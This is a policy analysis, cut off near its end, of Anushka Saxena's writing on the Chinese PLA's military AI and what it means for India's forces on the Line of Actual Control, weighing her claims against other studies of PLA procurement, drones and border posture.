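# Anushka Saxena on what China's military AI means for India

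## How Saxena reads China's military AI

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, is trying to build artificial intelligence into how it gathers information, makes decisions and fights. Much of the English-language research on this effort comes from American institutes, which measure it against the United States. The effort also matters to India, whose army faces the PLA across the Line of Actual Control (LAC), the undemarcated line that separates Indian-held from Chinese-held territory in the Himalayas.

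Anushka Saxena studies the PLA from an Indian perspective. She is an Associate Fellow at the Takshashila Institution, a public-policy centre in Bengaluru, and curates its weekly newsletter, "Eye on China". Her staff page there, *Anushka Saxena*, lists her subjects as the PLA and its reforms, China-Taiwan relations and Indian foreign policy. It does not list AI, which she studies as one part of the PLA's modernisation. She reads what the Chinese military and the Party press publish, sometimes in translation, and compares it with the work of other military analysts.

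### Informatization and intelligentization

In 2020 Xi Jinping, head of the Party and its military commission, summed up the PLA's path as mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, according to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND. Mechanization means having enough modern weapons of sufficient quality. Saxena draws on Chinese texts to explain the other two terms in *Assessing Operations and 'Jointness' in the PLA Western Theater Command* (2024). Informatized warfare, she writes, uses information technology as an "adhesive force" that turns separate services, platforms and support arms into one fighting system. Satellites, underwater drones and ground stations all contribute data to a shared picture of the battlefield, and the side with the better network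 has the advantage.

Intelligentized warfare is the next stage. It needs "intelligent weapons", which run on AI, and "intelligent forces", the people who support those weapons' decisions while acting as little as possible themselves. Saxena cites a January 2021 commentary on people.cn, a Party news site, that describes the shift in three stages. An army moves from "human-led with unmanned support" to "unmanned-led with human support", and finally to "rules with human, actions without human". The last phrase suggests that people set the limits in advance and machines fight within them.

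This ladder is one commentator's scheme. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and keeps its definitions deliberately vague. But similar ladders appear elsewhere. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's ground force, read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, published in 2023. In one sequence Takagi found, AI first improves a commander's decisions, then drafts whole operational plans, and finally dominates decision-making in battle.

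### The January 2026 article

Saxena addresses the subject most directly in *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?*, a short Takshashila Institution article from January 2026. She wrote it ahead of that February's AI Impact Summit in India, as a guide for Indian policymakers to what the PLA is absorbing and where it struggles.

Saxena begins with the supply of military AI through military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining civilian research and industry to military needs. She argues that AI has spread quickly through China's commercial economy, so PLA officers and affiliated institutes can pool their strengths with civilian researchers. Deng Xiaoping's version of the policy, from 1978, encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present version in 2007, and Xi Jinping has used it to bring civilian technology into the military.

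*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), another CSET study, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and looked closely at the 338 suppliers with at least two contracts. Close to three-quarters of these suppliers were firms that declared no state ownership, most of them fairly young. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions, but eleven of the fifteen biggest winners were state companies or defence-affiliated institutions. The contracts with a published value came to $535.5 million over the two years, which is tiny compared with China's military budget. Civilian firms do supply the PLA, then, but their visible contracts are mostly small, and McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether the fusion policy had made this access possible.

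Saxena gives the "military LLM" as an example of what the route produces. This is a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, adapted for intelligence work. She says university-affiliated researchers take models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and feed them open sources, agents' reports, intercepted signals, geospatial data and technical intelligence. The models then produce finished assessments, recommendations and early warnings for commanders.

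Saxena's use of the present tense somewhat overstates the evidence. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a survey for the security company Recorded Future, found the same five kinds of intelligence in a patent application from December 2024, in which a state-owned defence research institute proposed training such a model. The application does not show that anyone has built the model or that a commander uses it. The university researchers in Haver's survey instead co-authored a model for open-source intelligence, built on Llama, from the American company Meta. The evidence on DeepSeek has since become stronger. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, counted dozens of procurement documents over six months in which the PLA explicitly requested tools based on DeepSeek's models. But their Jamestown Foundation article describes adoption as "nascent",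 and some PLA experts complain of unstable outputs and over-aggressive target assignments.

PLA doctrine treats an enemy force as a "system of systems", in which sensors, communication links, command posts and weapons depend on one another. If a few key nodes fail, the rest can no longer work together. Saxena writes that AI may find these vulnerable nodes and recommend packages of precision strikes against them.

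*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes the same doctrine and compares it with what the PLA has tried to buy, using more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. Many of the requests concerned targeting, mostly the early steps of finding a target, fixing its position and tracking it. A few dealt with assessing damage after a strike. So there is better evidence that the PLA wants software to find targets than that it wants software to choose among strikes.

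The last capability Saxena lists is electronic warfare, where machine learning can classify signals in a crowded radio environment and adjust jamming and deception in real time. The procurement record closely matches her account. Probasco and colleagues found requests for tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications, for a library of interference algorithms, and for algorithms to counteract an enemy's jamming.

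### Drones and autonomy

Saxena had looked at drones in more detail a little over two years before that article. *China's Approach to Military Unmanned Aerial Vehicles and Drone Autonomy* (September 2023) is a slide document that covers both official ambitions and particular aircraft. The WJ-700, a long-endurance drone from a state missile maker, checks its own equipment and takes off and lands at the press of a button, with a human supervising. The state electronics group CETC flew swarms of 67 fixed-wing drones in 2016, 119 in 2017 and 200 by 2020. Chinese researchers reported that an AI pilot outperformed human pilots in a simulated dogfight. The Zhu Hai Yun, a research ship that can act as a mothership to drones, navigates by itself but still needs people aboard to manage its energy and to work a joystick for precise positioning.

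These are demonstrations, and some prove more than others. Saxena includes the light shows of the private firm EHang, which flew 1,374 drones over Xi'an in 2018 and had trouble synchronising them. The firm blamed outside interference with the satellite positioning of 496 drones. Drones that fell out of formation landed on their own, which Saxena counts as evidence of AI. This is weak evidence, since a simple fail-safe rule would produce the same behaviour and the drones were not under attack.

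The document's most useful evidence shows the limits of China's military AI. Saxena quotes a 2023 industry report by Research Capital, a Hunan-based firm, which rates the intelligence level of Chinese military drones as "still relatively low". Most used simple remote control or pre-programmed flight and depended heavily on a ground station, so they coped badly with surprises and jamming. The report also describes high financial, technical and compliance barriers to private firms, which left state companies and military institutes in charge of the field. These barriers suggest that military-civil fusion is less smooth than her later article makes it look. In May 2026, *'Hellish Difficulty'*, her piece on a new shipborne drone, still listed AI-enabled control, engine performance and the inability of PLA personnel to adapt consistently to new technology among the constraints.

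### AI as a shortcut

Her main criticism of the PLA follows from this gap between demonstration and use. In the January article for the Takshashila Institution, she argues that PLA writings often treat AI as a shortcut that makes up for a lack of combat experience and mature doctrine. This may hide deeper "software" problems in training, joint command of different services and campaign design. For example, air and ground units that have never learned to work together will not learn to do so from a program that recommends how.

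Other analysts hold similar views. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) presents AI-driven cognitive warfare and military-civil fusion as ways to offset the PLA's lack of modern combat experience. Probasco and colleagues think decision aids matter especially to the PLA because it distrusts its officers' judgement. Wang and colleagues are more cautious and suggest watching for signs that the PLA might use advanced AI to compensate for commanders' shortcomings.

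Takagi found the purest version of the shortcut in the PLA Daily. It starts from AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at the board game Go after training on human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, studied no human games, played millions of matches against itself, and beat AlphaGo. The argument is that AI could likewise predict future wars without learning from human experience of war. If that were right, it would hardly matter that China has not fought a war for a long time.

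Bresnick's study shows why China's lack of combat experience probably does matter. He read 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 in which PLA officers, defence engineers and academics discussed the obstacles to military AI. Several worried that China has no combat data for training intelligent weapons because it has not fought a war in over four decades. Exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting, and some military data exists only on paper. War, unlike Go, has no fixed rules that a computer can reproduce exactly, so a model trained on simulations inherits its designers' misunderstandings of war. AI is supposed to make up for China's missing combat experience, but training it requires data from that experience. This argument supports Saxena's conclusion and is stronger than the one in her article.

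It also shows that the PLA's own experts have seen the problem. Of Takagi's 370 articles, 132 dealt with intelligentization, and the largest group he identified was 40 articles on military decision-making. He found enthusiasm, but also warnings about biased training data, weapons that escape control, and wars that escalate faster than politicians can follow. He concludes that the PLA is deeply aware of AI's limits and bets on it anyway, because it expects AI to create new forms of war whose rules the PLA could set. Takagi gives examples of such bets failing and succeeding. Theorists in the 1920s wrongly thought bombers alone could win wars, but the German army worked out blitzkrieg while the tank was still immature, and then beat a French army that had more and better tanks.

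Saxena reports an internal debate. Her example of a sceptic is Wang Ronghui, a scholar previously associated with the PLA's Academy of Armored Forces Engineering. Wang accepts that "man-machine intelligent collaboration" makes fighting more efficient but holds that winning takes human initiative, thought and creativity. Similarly, Takagi found PLA Daily articles arguing that humans will always remain the decisive factor.

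She also cites a PLA Daily article that recommends ChatGPT for basic tasks such as data analysis and decision support, and warns that troops in a real conflict might come to rely on language models over peacetime norms and manuals. Haver's summary of what seems to be the same article, by Hu Xiaofeng from March 2023, includes the recommendation but not the warning, so the warning may be Saxena's own. The article dates from the first months of ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what PLA officers think of language models now.

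The "shortcut" charge holds only as a claim about priorities. PLA writers know the risks but still hope AI will let the force skip some of the slow work of learning to fight.

### The August 2026 diagnosis

By the summer of 2026 Saxena had turned from the PLA's theorists to its management. *China's PLA Is Entering A Dangerous New Phase* (2026), an opinion piece for the Indian broadcaster NDTV, reviews the force's targets on its 99th anniversary. The PLA should basically complete informatization and enter the advanced stage of intelligentization by 2027, its centenary, basically achieve defence modernisation by 2035, and become a world-class military by 2049. Saxena treats 2027 as only a capability milestone. She writes that an invasion of Taiwan is operationally possible tomorrow, and that the threat to prepare for is steady modernisation. One could add that the PLA can easily declare a target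 met when the target has no public definition.

Saxena names three unresolved problems. Intelligentization is going slowly. Graft persists, as do what the Party calls "official airs", its term for officers acting as if they were above the rules. The PLA has also not managed to put quality before quantity. For the last, she cites a Politburo study session held just before the anniversary, where development without quality was described as useless and some of it as a "burden" on the armed forces. She takes this as an oblique admission that the Party wasted part of a decade's reform budget. The inference is reasonable, though she quotes nothing about a specific programme or sum.

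On corruption, she points to the purge of Zhang Youxia, former vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and to a PLA Daily commentary that attacked privilege as well as bribery. She does not explain how this affects AI, but there is a hint in her May piece on drones, which notes that the last two chairmen of AVIC, the state company responsible for the aircraft, lost their posts over corruption and rigging charges.

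On AI itself, the key source is an explainer that the state news agency Xinhua published on 3 August. It says that algorithms now determine victory and calls for unmanned forces to have a fixed place in the PLA's organisation. It also lists three weaknesses: poor integration of intelligent systems, insufficient adaptation of algorithms, and weak combat effectiveness. The first two resemble complaints in the articles Bresnick studied, which described systems developed in "scattered and chaotic conditions" and models that generalise badly outside their training data. If these are the same faults, the PLA has had them for at least four years.

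Saxena also notes that the anniversary texts promote an "Integrated National Strategic System and Capabilities", which she calls a modern successor to military-civil fusion. It may be closer to a new label, since McFaul and colleagues observe that Beijing has used the older term less in recent years while its goals for the defence sector have stayed the same.

### What published writing can show

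Nearly all of this rests on documents, which reflect different stages between an idea and a working weapon. A theory article in the PLA Daily shows what the newspaper's editors think is worth discussing. A patent application shows that someone has a design. A request for proposals shows that a unit wants something and may have money for it, and an award notice shows that a supplier has agreed to deliver it. None of these documents shows that the technology works or that soldiers use it.

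The researchers who use these documents acknowledge their limits. Probasco and colleagues could not establish whether the requests led to workable systems, and they suspect that many were for prototypes. Bresnick warns that the writers he cites may not know of the latest work, could not write about it if they did, and may censor themselves. Haver points out that companies selling intelligence tools have an incentive to exaggerate. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* concludes that nobody can accurately measure from available information how far AI has entered the PLA's current forces. Hardware on display reveals little about what brigades actually have. Taipei Times (2025) reported that when the state arms maker Norinco unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle in February 2025, officials promoted it as a showcase.

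How an analyst describes the PLA also depends on which texts they read. Takagi and Bresnick both found frequent worry about escalation and loss of control. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 PLA-related articles from January 2024 to July 2025 and found little attention to either. Perhaps opinion shifted, censorship tightened, or the journals differ.

Saxena's evidence has the same limits. Her descriptions of what the PLA wants and which faults its own press admits are well supported, but she gives too little evidence for her statements that commanders already use particular systems. Accounts of exercises bring her closest to what happens in the field, because they describe specific types of units doing set tasks and sometimes failing at them. Her 2024 study of the Western Theater Command, the PLA's joint command for operations towards India, draws heavily on these accounts.

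## The military balance on the India-China border

India and China have never agreed where the Line of Actual Control (LAC) runs. Each army patrols up to the line as it understands it, so patrols meet where the two claims overlap. In June 2020, a confrontation in the Galwan Valley, in Ladakh, turned into a hand-to-hand fight that killed twenty Indian soldiers and, by China's count, four Chinese. Both governments sent reinforcements that year. In *The Evolving China-India Military Balance*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Lalwani (2026) estimates that India sent up to 60,000 troops and China perhaps 20,000.

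An agreement in October 2024 ended the face-offs at Depsang and Demchok, also in Ladakh, and reopened some patrol routes that Indian soldiers had lost since 2020. But a year later, according to Lalwani, both armies still had about as many soldiers forward as before the agreement. The head of India's border police has also spoken of continuing face-offs further east, in Arunachal Pradesh. Soon afterwards, in October 2026, India's foreign ministry said that Chinese departures from established patrolling patterns disturb the border, according to Outlook India's *'India-China Border Areas Gets Disturbed From Time To Time'* (2026).

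### The 2024 study

Saxena's main work on this border is her May 2024 study of the Western Theater Command. It is about "jointness", the ability of ground, air and missile units to fight under one commander with shared information, and AI is only part of the background.

Saxena works mostly from official Chinese sources, such as PLA Daily articles and state television reports, and adds research by foreign military analysts. She says that, with a few exceptions, she does not examine doctrine for particular arms such as armour and artillery, or what the command buys. She also excludes the People's Armed Police, which helps keep snowed-in mountain roads open. The procurement gap matters most for AI, because tenders and contracts are some of the clearest evidence of which AI tools the PLA wants.

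The command dates from February 2016. Under the older system of military regions, commanders struggled to train the services together on equal terms, and in wartime the General Staff Department in Beijing would have supplied an ad hoc commander. Now the theater's leaders direct its ground, air and missile forces in operations, while the headquarters of each service organise, equip and train them. The command has two group armies, the 76th and the 77th. Unlike other theaters, it also has two large military districts, Tibet and Xinjiang.

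A joint operations command centre connects these forces. Saxena cites a 2022 PLA Daily report that calls the centre the "smartest brain" and describes a team of officers, mostly aged 35 or under, who simulate battles and give commanders data and advice. This is the closest the study comes to describing machine-aided command, but staff can run simulations without AI, and Saxena does not say which tools these officers use.

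Saxena traces the first "roadmap" for jointness to a meeting of over 100 officers within weeks of the command's creation. The officers wanted firmer control of the border and of Tibet and Xinjiang, a "small but refined" command centre, and a better picture of the airspace. She groups the command's work since then into combat training, adapting to the terrain, and air superiority together with transport.

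### Training, terrain and air power

In the exercises Saxena describes, a commander announces the mission, the troops take up positions, and the organisers introduce a surprise. Assessors then pass or fail the unit on how quickly it relayed orders and how well its members coped, sometimes with jobs outside their speciality.

In August 2018 an anti-aircraft artillery unit from Xinjiang failed such a test in the Tianshan mountains. It reconnoitred, set up communications and fired as soon as it occupied its positions, as planned. Then simulated enemy aircraft climbed at random, switched between low and medium altitude, and attacked the guns. The damage assessment showed many of the positions in flames. A few months earlier, inspectors at one of the command's air force brigades had picked soldiers at random and found that men who performed well in formation gave unclear orders and moved awkwardly.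 The command responded by inspecting senior officers first.

Military newspapers are more believable when they print failures like these. But both cases are from 2018, so they show what the PLA was trying to fix then rather than how well it would fight now.

An air force unit in the deserts of Xinjiang also trained with drones, testing whether the GJ-2, an armed reconnaissance drone, could find, identify and attack several targets in one flight. (Saxena dates the report to August 2023, but her footnote leads to a Global Times article from September 2022.) Remote operators flew the aircraft, and Saxena writes that the PLA judges such tests by how well the operators handle it in different terrain, altitudes and weather.

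Altitude affects the command's equipment, troops and supplies. A small quadcopter that can lift two kilograms at sea level may reliably carry only 800 grams in the high Himalayas, according to the trade publication IADB (2026). Troops bound for Tibet change from ordinary trains to carriages with an oxygen supply. Saxena treats a new water pipe to a radar station at about 4,000 metres as a military achievement, because snow sometimes blocked the water trucks.

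Since 2018 the command has also built concealed army command posts near the snow line in the Kunlun mountains, and has moved some of them every few months. Saxena writes that some of these positions have gradually restricted Indian access to key patrolling points along the LAC. She cites a January 2023 article in The Hindu about a research paper, which said India had lost access to 26 of 65 patrolling points in eastern Ladakh.

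The evidence that Indian patrols have lost access is stronger than the evidence for what caused it. Saxena does not link any particular hidden post to a particular lost patrol point. Lalwani instead attributes some of the loss to buffer zones on land India regards as its own, which were negotiated in earlier rounds of disengagement after Chinese troops had moved forward. Indian patrols still cannot enter these zones.

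The study's most relevant air example is the FH-95, a drone that can jam enemy electronics and carry out armed reconnaissance. Saxena says the PLA inducted a new variant in July 2022 and that the Xinjiang Military District was the first to test it. The Global Times headline she cites says only that the drone had passed a performance test. The command has also placed some army air-defence battalions under an air force base, so that one commander can draw on the air force's long-range expertise and the army's skill against low-flying targets.

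Drones also carry supplies. In a November 2020 drill in Tibet that simulated enemy fire blocking supply vehicles, a drone unit flew hot food, water and medicine to troops at a mountain base. The official report credited the operators with judging the wind, temperature and terrain well enough to land the drones safely in bad weather. According to the report, the army's logistics department also planned to deliver weapons and ammunition by drone.

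### Networks before AI

None of these drones decides anything important by itself. They belong to the first of the three stages that Saxena takes from people.cn, in which humans lead and unmanned systems support them. The same is true of the Type 99A tank, which she describes as "informatized". It calculates firing data, aims automatically and shares enemy positions with other tanks, but fire-control computers have done much of this for decades.

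The study mostly documents informatization. It is still useful evidence about AI, because AI for commanders would depend on the same networks. In one snowfield exercise that Saxena cites, drones located targets and sent back their positions in real time, a communications team kept the command system running, and artillery simulated long-range strikes. Software could speed up this process by ranking the targets before the artillery strikes, but it would have no targets to rank if the drones could not fly or the connection failed.

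It is less clear whether AI would have helped in the failed air-defence exercise. A good algorithm might help a unit choose which of several erratic aircraft to shoot at. But if the unit failed because its officers gave slow or muddled orders, a faster recommendation would not have helped. The study gives too little detail to show why the unit failed.

The study therefore shows a command preparing for intelligentization but offers little evidence that it had begun to fight in an intelligentized way. Saxena's cases don't fully support her opening summary, which says the command works under conditions of both informatization and intelligentization.

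### Robots on the plateau

Younten (2026), in *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*, gives more recent evidence from closer to the border, involving more machines. Younten found four-legged robots in all the main army formations of the Western Theater Command. Some are modified versions of the Go2, a commercial robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree, and others are "Robot Wolves" that carry assault rifles. Younten writes that Unitree's technology reaches PLA units through universities with military links, outside the usual procurement timetable. If so, this is a good example of the military-civil fusion Saxena describes.

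The robots carry supplies, scout ahead of soldiers and take part in attacks. In a January 2025 exercise in Xinjiang, they carried loads of 25 to 40 kilograms. In July 2025, they scouted ahead of soldiers in a drill at 5,300 metres that simulated getting into an enemy barracks. In December 2025, a unit in Tibet used them above 4,300 metres for reconnaissance, mine clearance, armed strikes and medical support in one exercise. The 77th Group Army showed robot dogs with mounted rifles in February 2026.

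Younten concludes that the robots are now "theatre-wide" and part of standing doctrine. The evidence supports "theatre-wide" only in the sense that every major formation has used or displayed such robots at least once. The article lists nine entries from September 2024 to April 2026. One is a media report of plans to equip several brigades, and another is a Tibet unit's field evaluation of a robot dog carrying an acoustic weapon. It is not known how many robots each formation owns or whether any of the robots patrol the LAC.

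The word "autonomous" needs even more care, because Younten describes a move towards deterrence through autonomous capability but also says that the PLA emphasises "augmentation over autonomy", with unmanned systems supporting platforms that humans control. Younten also acknowledges that batteries last less than five hours, that line units lack the confidence and skill to use autonomous systems, and that all the article's primary evidence comes from Chinese state media and official social media accounts. Because a televised drill is partly a message to India, the people who make the footage have a reason to show the robots at their best.

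The escalation Younten warns about could happen without full autonomy, though. If a robot fired on an Indian patrol, or a hacked armed robot set off an exchange of fire, officers on both sides would have to work out what had happened while their soldiers were already in danger. India and China have no agreement on such weapons. Younten also cites reported PLA attempts to buy Nvidia chips for robot dogs, which would let the robots do more of their processing on board. These attempts are a sign of ambition, but no one has shown a robot on this border choosing its own human targets.

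A remotely controlled robot with a rifle can change a face-off even without AI, because it brings a gun into the confrontation. The two armies have mostly avoided gunfire, even at Galwan, and Lalwani thinks opening fire could turn a low-level confrontation into a conventional war.

### Who holds the advantage

Saxena calls the air contest a "tough capacity competition". Her figures come mainly from a March 2020 guide to the two countries' forces by Harvard's Belfer Center. It lists a little over 205,000 ground troops on each side, and 250 Indian fighters to China's 157. She adds that China has over 50 drones in the Western Theater Command, compared with India's four Herons and 68 ground-attack aircraft.

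These figures are old, and they don't all measure the same thing. The Belfer guide came out three months before Galwan, so it leaves out the reinforcements that followed. The Chinese figure covers drones across a whole theater, while the four Herons come from a November 2021 report of a single delivery to the Indian Army, which is a poor measure of India's drone fleet. The gap may well have been large, but fifty to four probably exaggerates it.

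Lalwani thinks the overall balance significantly favours China. He bases this instead on what would keep an army supplied and what could stop its opponent's aircraft from flying. China has built or improved 16 airfields in Tibet that can serve civilian and military aircraft, about half of them close to the disputed border. Its roads and railways let it bring troops in quickly and move them between sectors. According to the Pentagon reports he cites, the Western Theater Command had four missile brigades in 2020 and nine in 2025.

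India can have more fighters nearby and still lose that advantage if Chinese missiles crater its runways. Lalwani adds that China's PCL-191 rocket artillery can hit targets 300 to 500 kilometres away, while India's rocket launchers reach 75 kilometres. In a wargame he played about two years before his testimony, Chinese strikes cut the rate of Indian air sorties in the region to less than half, and the Indian team had no effective response. He presents this as a personal anecdote, and it is weak evidence because a wargame's result depends on what its designers assume about each side's weapons.

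India's advantage in the air has a physical basis. Thin air on the Tibetan plateau forces Chinese jets to take off with lighter loads, and a former Indian air chief, B.S. Dhanoa, told NDTV that China's problem in Tibet was deployment rather than a lack of aircraft. He was speaking about 36 hardened shelters at Lhunze, near Arunachal Pradesh, which would protect aircraft based there. Jets flying from a base so close to the border can also carry less fuel and more weapons. The Observer Research Foundation (2026), an Indian think tank, also sees China's newer fighters gradually tilting the air balance over the Himalayas towards China. Saxena's figure of 250 to 157 probably describes a lead that has since been shrinking.

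India has also been building along the border. Rana (2026) reports in *What IAF's Gajraj landing at Nyoma, the border with China, means* that India's air force landed a heavy Il-76 transport in November 2026 at Nyoma, an airfield in eastern Ladakh that is over 13,600 feet up and had opened only a year earlier. Lalwani acknowledges this effort but thinks India is still catching up.

*A Baseline Assessment of the PLA Army's Border Reinforcement Operations* (Blasko, 2024), which Saxena also cites, is less alarming. It uses mainly satellite images to study Aksai Chin, a high desert that China holds and India claims, and finds PLA units that appear ready to stay there indefinitely in a defensive posture. The command is responsible for nearly half of China's landmass with only about a quarter of the PLA's ground force. Blasko's findings need not contradict Lalwani's. Blasko describes how one group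 of units is positioned, while Lalwani asks what China could do with everything in reach, and a force in defensive positions can still have the missiles to attack.

Analysts disagree about how well Chinese soldiers cope with the altitude. Lalwani counts altitude as a Chinese advantage, because PLA troops already live on the plateau and move over fairly flat ground while Indian troops must climb. Younten says that PLA soldiers, mostly Han Chinese from the lowlands, still adapt badly, and gives this as a reason for the robots. Shah (2026), in *An Hour of Oxygen*, similarly calls the PLA's Himalayan troops "brittle". The oxygen trains and insulated barracks that Saxena describes fit either view, since they show both a serious problem and an army spending money on it. Nobody in this debate directly compares how Indian and Chinese units perform at the same height.

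Lalwani bases his judgement chiefly on missiles, roads, airfields and geography. He also credits the PLA with better electronic warfare and more integrated command networks, but AI has almost no part in his case. If he is right, China could hold a serious advantage on this border even if intelligentization went badly.

### From forecast to doubt

Saxena ended her 2024 study by predicting that the Western Theater Command would probably step up its efforts over the next few years and become a joint force that could fight and win, above all in intelligentized warfare. Her evidence for the growing effort is stronger than her evidence that it will succeed. She describes new equipment, common procedures and many exercises, but no test against an opponent who was free to fight back over several days.

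In August 2026 she was more doubtful about the PLA as a whole, describing its intelligentization as slow and poorly integrated. This bears directly on the 2024 forecast, which expected the command to do especially well in intelligentized war. She has not said whether she would now revise it. The two views can be reconciled if the command has improved at ordinary joint operations while its AI lags behind, which is roughly what the evidence from the border suggests.

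She also pays more attention now to how China uses its forces between wars. *The Chinese PLA @ 99…* (Saxena, 2026) describes a goal of keeping troops in continuous use through long deployments, long-range patrols and "grey-zone" operations, which put pressure on an opponent without starting a war. This danger is more familiar to India than a sudden invasion, and it fits Blasko's description of units settling in at Aksai Chin. Saxena still writes about the high-altitude troops, and the Takshashila Institution published her blog post "What's the PLA Doing at Freezing Heights? Writing a Book About Itself" on 16 November 2026.

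In her August article for NDTV, Saxena argues that China's military purges give India's armed forces time to prepare until Xi has rebuilt the high command, which she expects at or before the Party Congress of October 2027. She describes this window as "more expansive" and yet "shorter than ever before".

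## What she wants India to do, and what India is doing

In her August article, Saxena does not spell out how India should use that time. Her most direct advice came two years earlier, in *How to become combat-ready*, which The Indian Express published in June 2024, a month after her study of the Western Theater Command came out. In it, she explained what India should learn from the PLA.

### The 2024 advice

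The line under the headline puts China "miles ahead" in army preparedness, but newspapers usually write such lines themselves. Saxena's own phrase, "many steps ahead", refers to joint command.

She wants India to study the theater command's organisation, training and priorities. She suggests that published failures, such as the 2018 air-defence test, could give Indian planners clues to the command's weaknesses.

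She thinks India should then focus on countering what the command develops. Her main example is air defence, where China is combining army and air force systems. She presents India's investment in very short-range and shoulder-fired missiles as a response. But these weapons match the Chinese effort more than they counter it, because they threaten Chinese aircraft but do nothing about the Chinese missiles that threaten Indian aircraft.

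Her other two recommendations are more specific. She wants India to set a concrete timeline for its integrated theatre commands, which would put the army, navy and air force units in each region under one officer. This recommendation responds to the PLA's reforms since 2015, which gave China such commands. She also wants a larger, "non-lapsable" modernisation fund, though she doesn't say how large. Indian ministries normally lose money they have not spent by the end of the financial year, which makes it hard to pay for weapons that arrive late.

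Saxena does not pair the fund with a Chinese practice. The closest one in the article is the Xinjiang Military District's six rounds of weapons acquisition in May 2021. She writes that the last two rounds were solely about air superiority, but one of the two weapons she names, the PHL-11, is a rocket launcher for hitting ground targets.

Saxena does not mention AI anywhere in the article, which is about informatization.

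### Drones and the people who fly them

On 30 April 2026 an unofficial photograph of the GJ-21 stealth drone, a naval version of the GJ-11 combat drone, began circulating on Chinese military forums. In her May article for NDTV, Saxena explained why India should care. The GJ-21 has a reported combat radius of up to 1,500 kilometres, and she writes that it could strike deep inside a country's mainland when combined with long-range precision weapons. She puts its likely cost at a little over $30 million, compared with up to $80 million for China's J-35 stealth fighter, so China could build it in larger numbers. One Chinese analyst she cites thinks the new assault ship Sichuan could carry up to 19 on its deck.

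The land-based GJ-11 is a more immediate problem for India than the GJ-21. Images from 2025 show it at Shigatse air base in Tibet, which is 3,800 metres above sea level and a short flight from the Indian state of Sikkim. Saxena expects China to deploy the GJ-21 in the South China Sea, where most of the Indian mainland would be out of its reach. She advises India only to watch these aircraft "keenly", and does not discuss which air defences or drones India would need.

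Her Takshashila working paper *Traffic in the Air* (2024), which covers drones in general, describes what she thinks a country takes on when it buys them. She objects to the word "unmanned" because a drone needs pilots, ground and maintenance crews, people to manage its data links, and someone to authorise a lethal strike. Most battlefield drones use short-range radio, so their operators must be near the fighting, and she doubts that civilians who fly commercial drones could cope with the strain. For larger drones, she cites a 2015 American audit, which found that new operators trained for eight weeks on basic flight and another 12 to 25 weeks on one type of aircraft.

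The training figures support her argument better than her cost figures do. She estimates that four American Reaper drones cost about $40 million to buy and run, and that their operators' salaries add $200,000 a year, or half of one per cent of that sum. However, she counts only one operator per aircraft and no other crew. An army expanding its drone force would probably run short of trained people long before it ran short of money to pay them.

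Saxena also argues that drones are "evolutionary, and not revolutionary". Ukraine withdrew its Turkish TB-2 drones for more than a year after Russian air defences began shooting them down. The enemy can buy cheap drones too, so any advantage spreads quickly. AI could help if it let one person manage a self-coordinating swarm, but small drones carry small payloads, and even a swarm may not match an artillery salvo. She expected experiments with AI-enabled drones and swarms to become central "a decade or so from now". That forecast already looked late, because she describes Chinese swarm tests going back to 2016.

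India has begun to train more drone operators. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the army set a goal of nineteen drone training centres by January 2026, and the Border Security Force opened its first drone warfare school in June 2025. Both steps fit Saxena's emphasis on people, although the number of centres doesn't measure how well their graduates fly at high altitude.

### A warning in Arunachal Pradesh

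Saxena's earliest comments on AI and India come from *The Quest for Supremacy and Sagacity in AI* (Saxena 2023), her review of *Four Battlegrounds*, a book by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre about international competition in AI. She takes from Scharre the point that a trustworthy algorithm needs data from different contexts and different sets of people. India's huge population produces a lot of potential training data, but does not by itself supply that variety. This is a bigger problem for a border force, since a model could not learn how Chinese troops move before an incursion from the records of a billion Indian consumers.

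She also concludes that states must invest in better AI and in countering its misuse. Her examples of misuse are deepfakes and invented text rather than weapons.

The best public example of Indian military AI on this border depended on the narrower kind of data. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Lt Gen Dinesh Singh Rana, who heads India's Strategic Forces Command, described his earlier service as a corps commander in Arunachal Pradesh. Myind's *Army used AI to predict and stop Chinese move along LAC* (2026) recounts that his troops used a cheap, locally developed AI system to detect signs of a Chinese build-up in a disputed area, and eventually predicted when the Chinese would move. This gave the army time to position troops and plan for evacuation, and Rana said India suffered no casualties.

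This is a single success, reported by the officer in charge. At least in Myind's account, he did not give a date for the move, name the system or say how often it had raised false alarms. The false alarm rate matters because a system that warns of a Chinese move every week will eventually be right. It is also unclear how much the software added to what experienced intelligence officers could already see.

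Even so, the account is more useful than a demonstration, because it describes a commander acting on a warning during a real confrontation. It also complicates the view that China is far ahead, because a single Indian corps got practical value from inexpensive AI without a theatre command or a large national programme. The general recommended cheap, scalable tools over dependence on expensive systems, and called for an AI security doctrine that would cover the economy, cyber security and space as well as the military.

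### Rules and money

India has had the institutions for a national programme for some years. India Strategic's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* reproduces a minister's written reply to Parliament that describes them. The Defence Minister chairs a Defence AI Council, which gives guidance and support to the armed forces. A Defence AI Project Agency, under the Secretary for Defence Production, is responsible for bringing AI into defence organisations.

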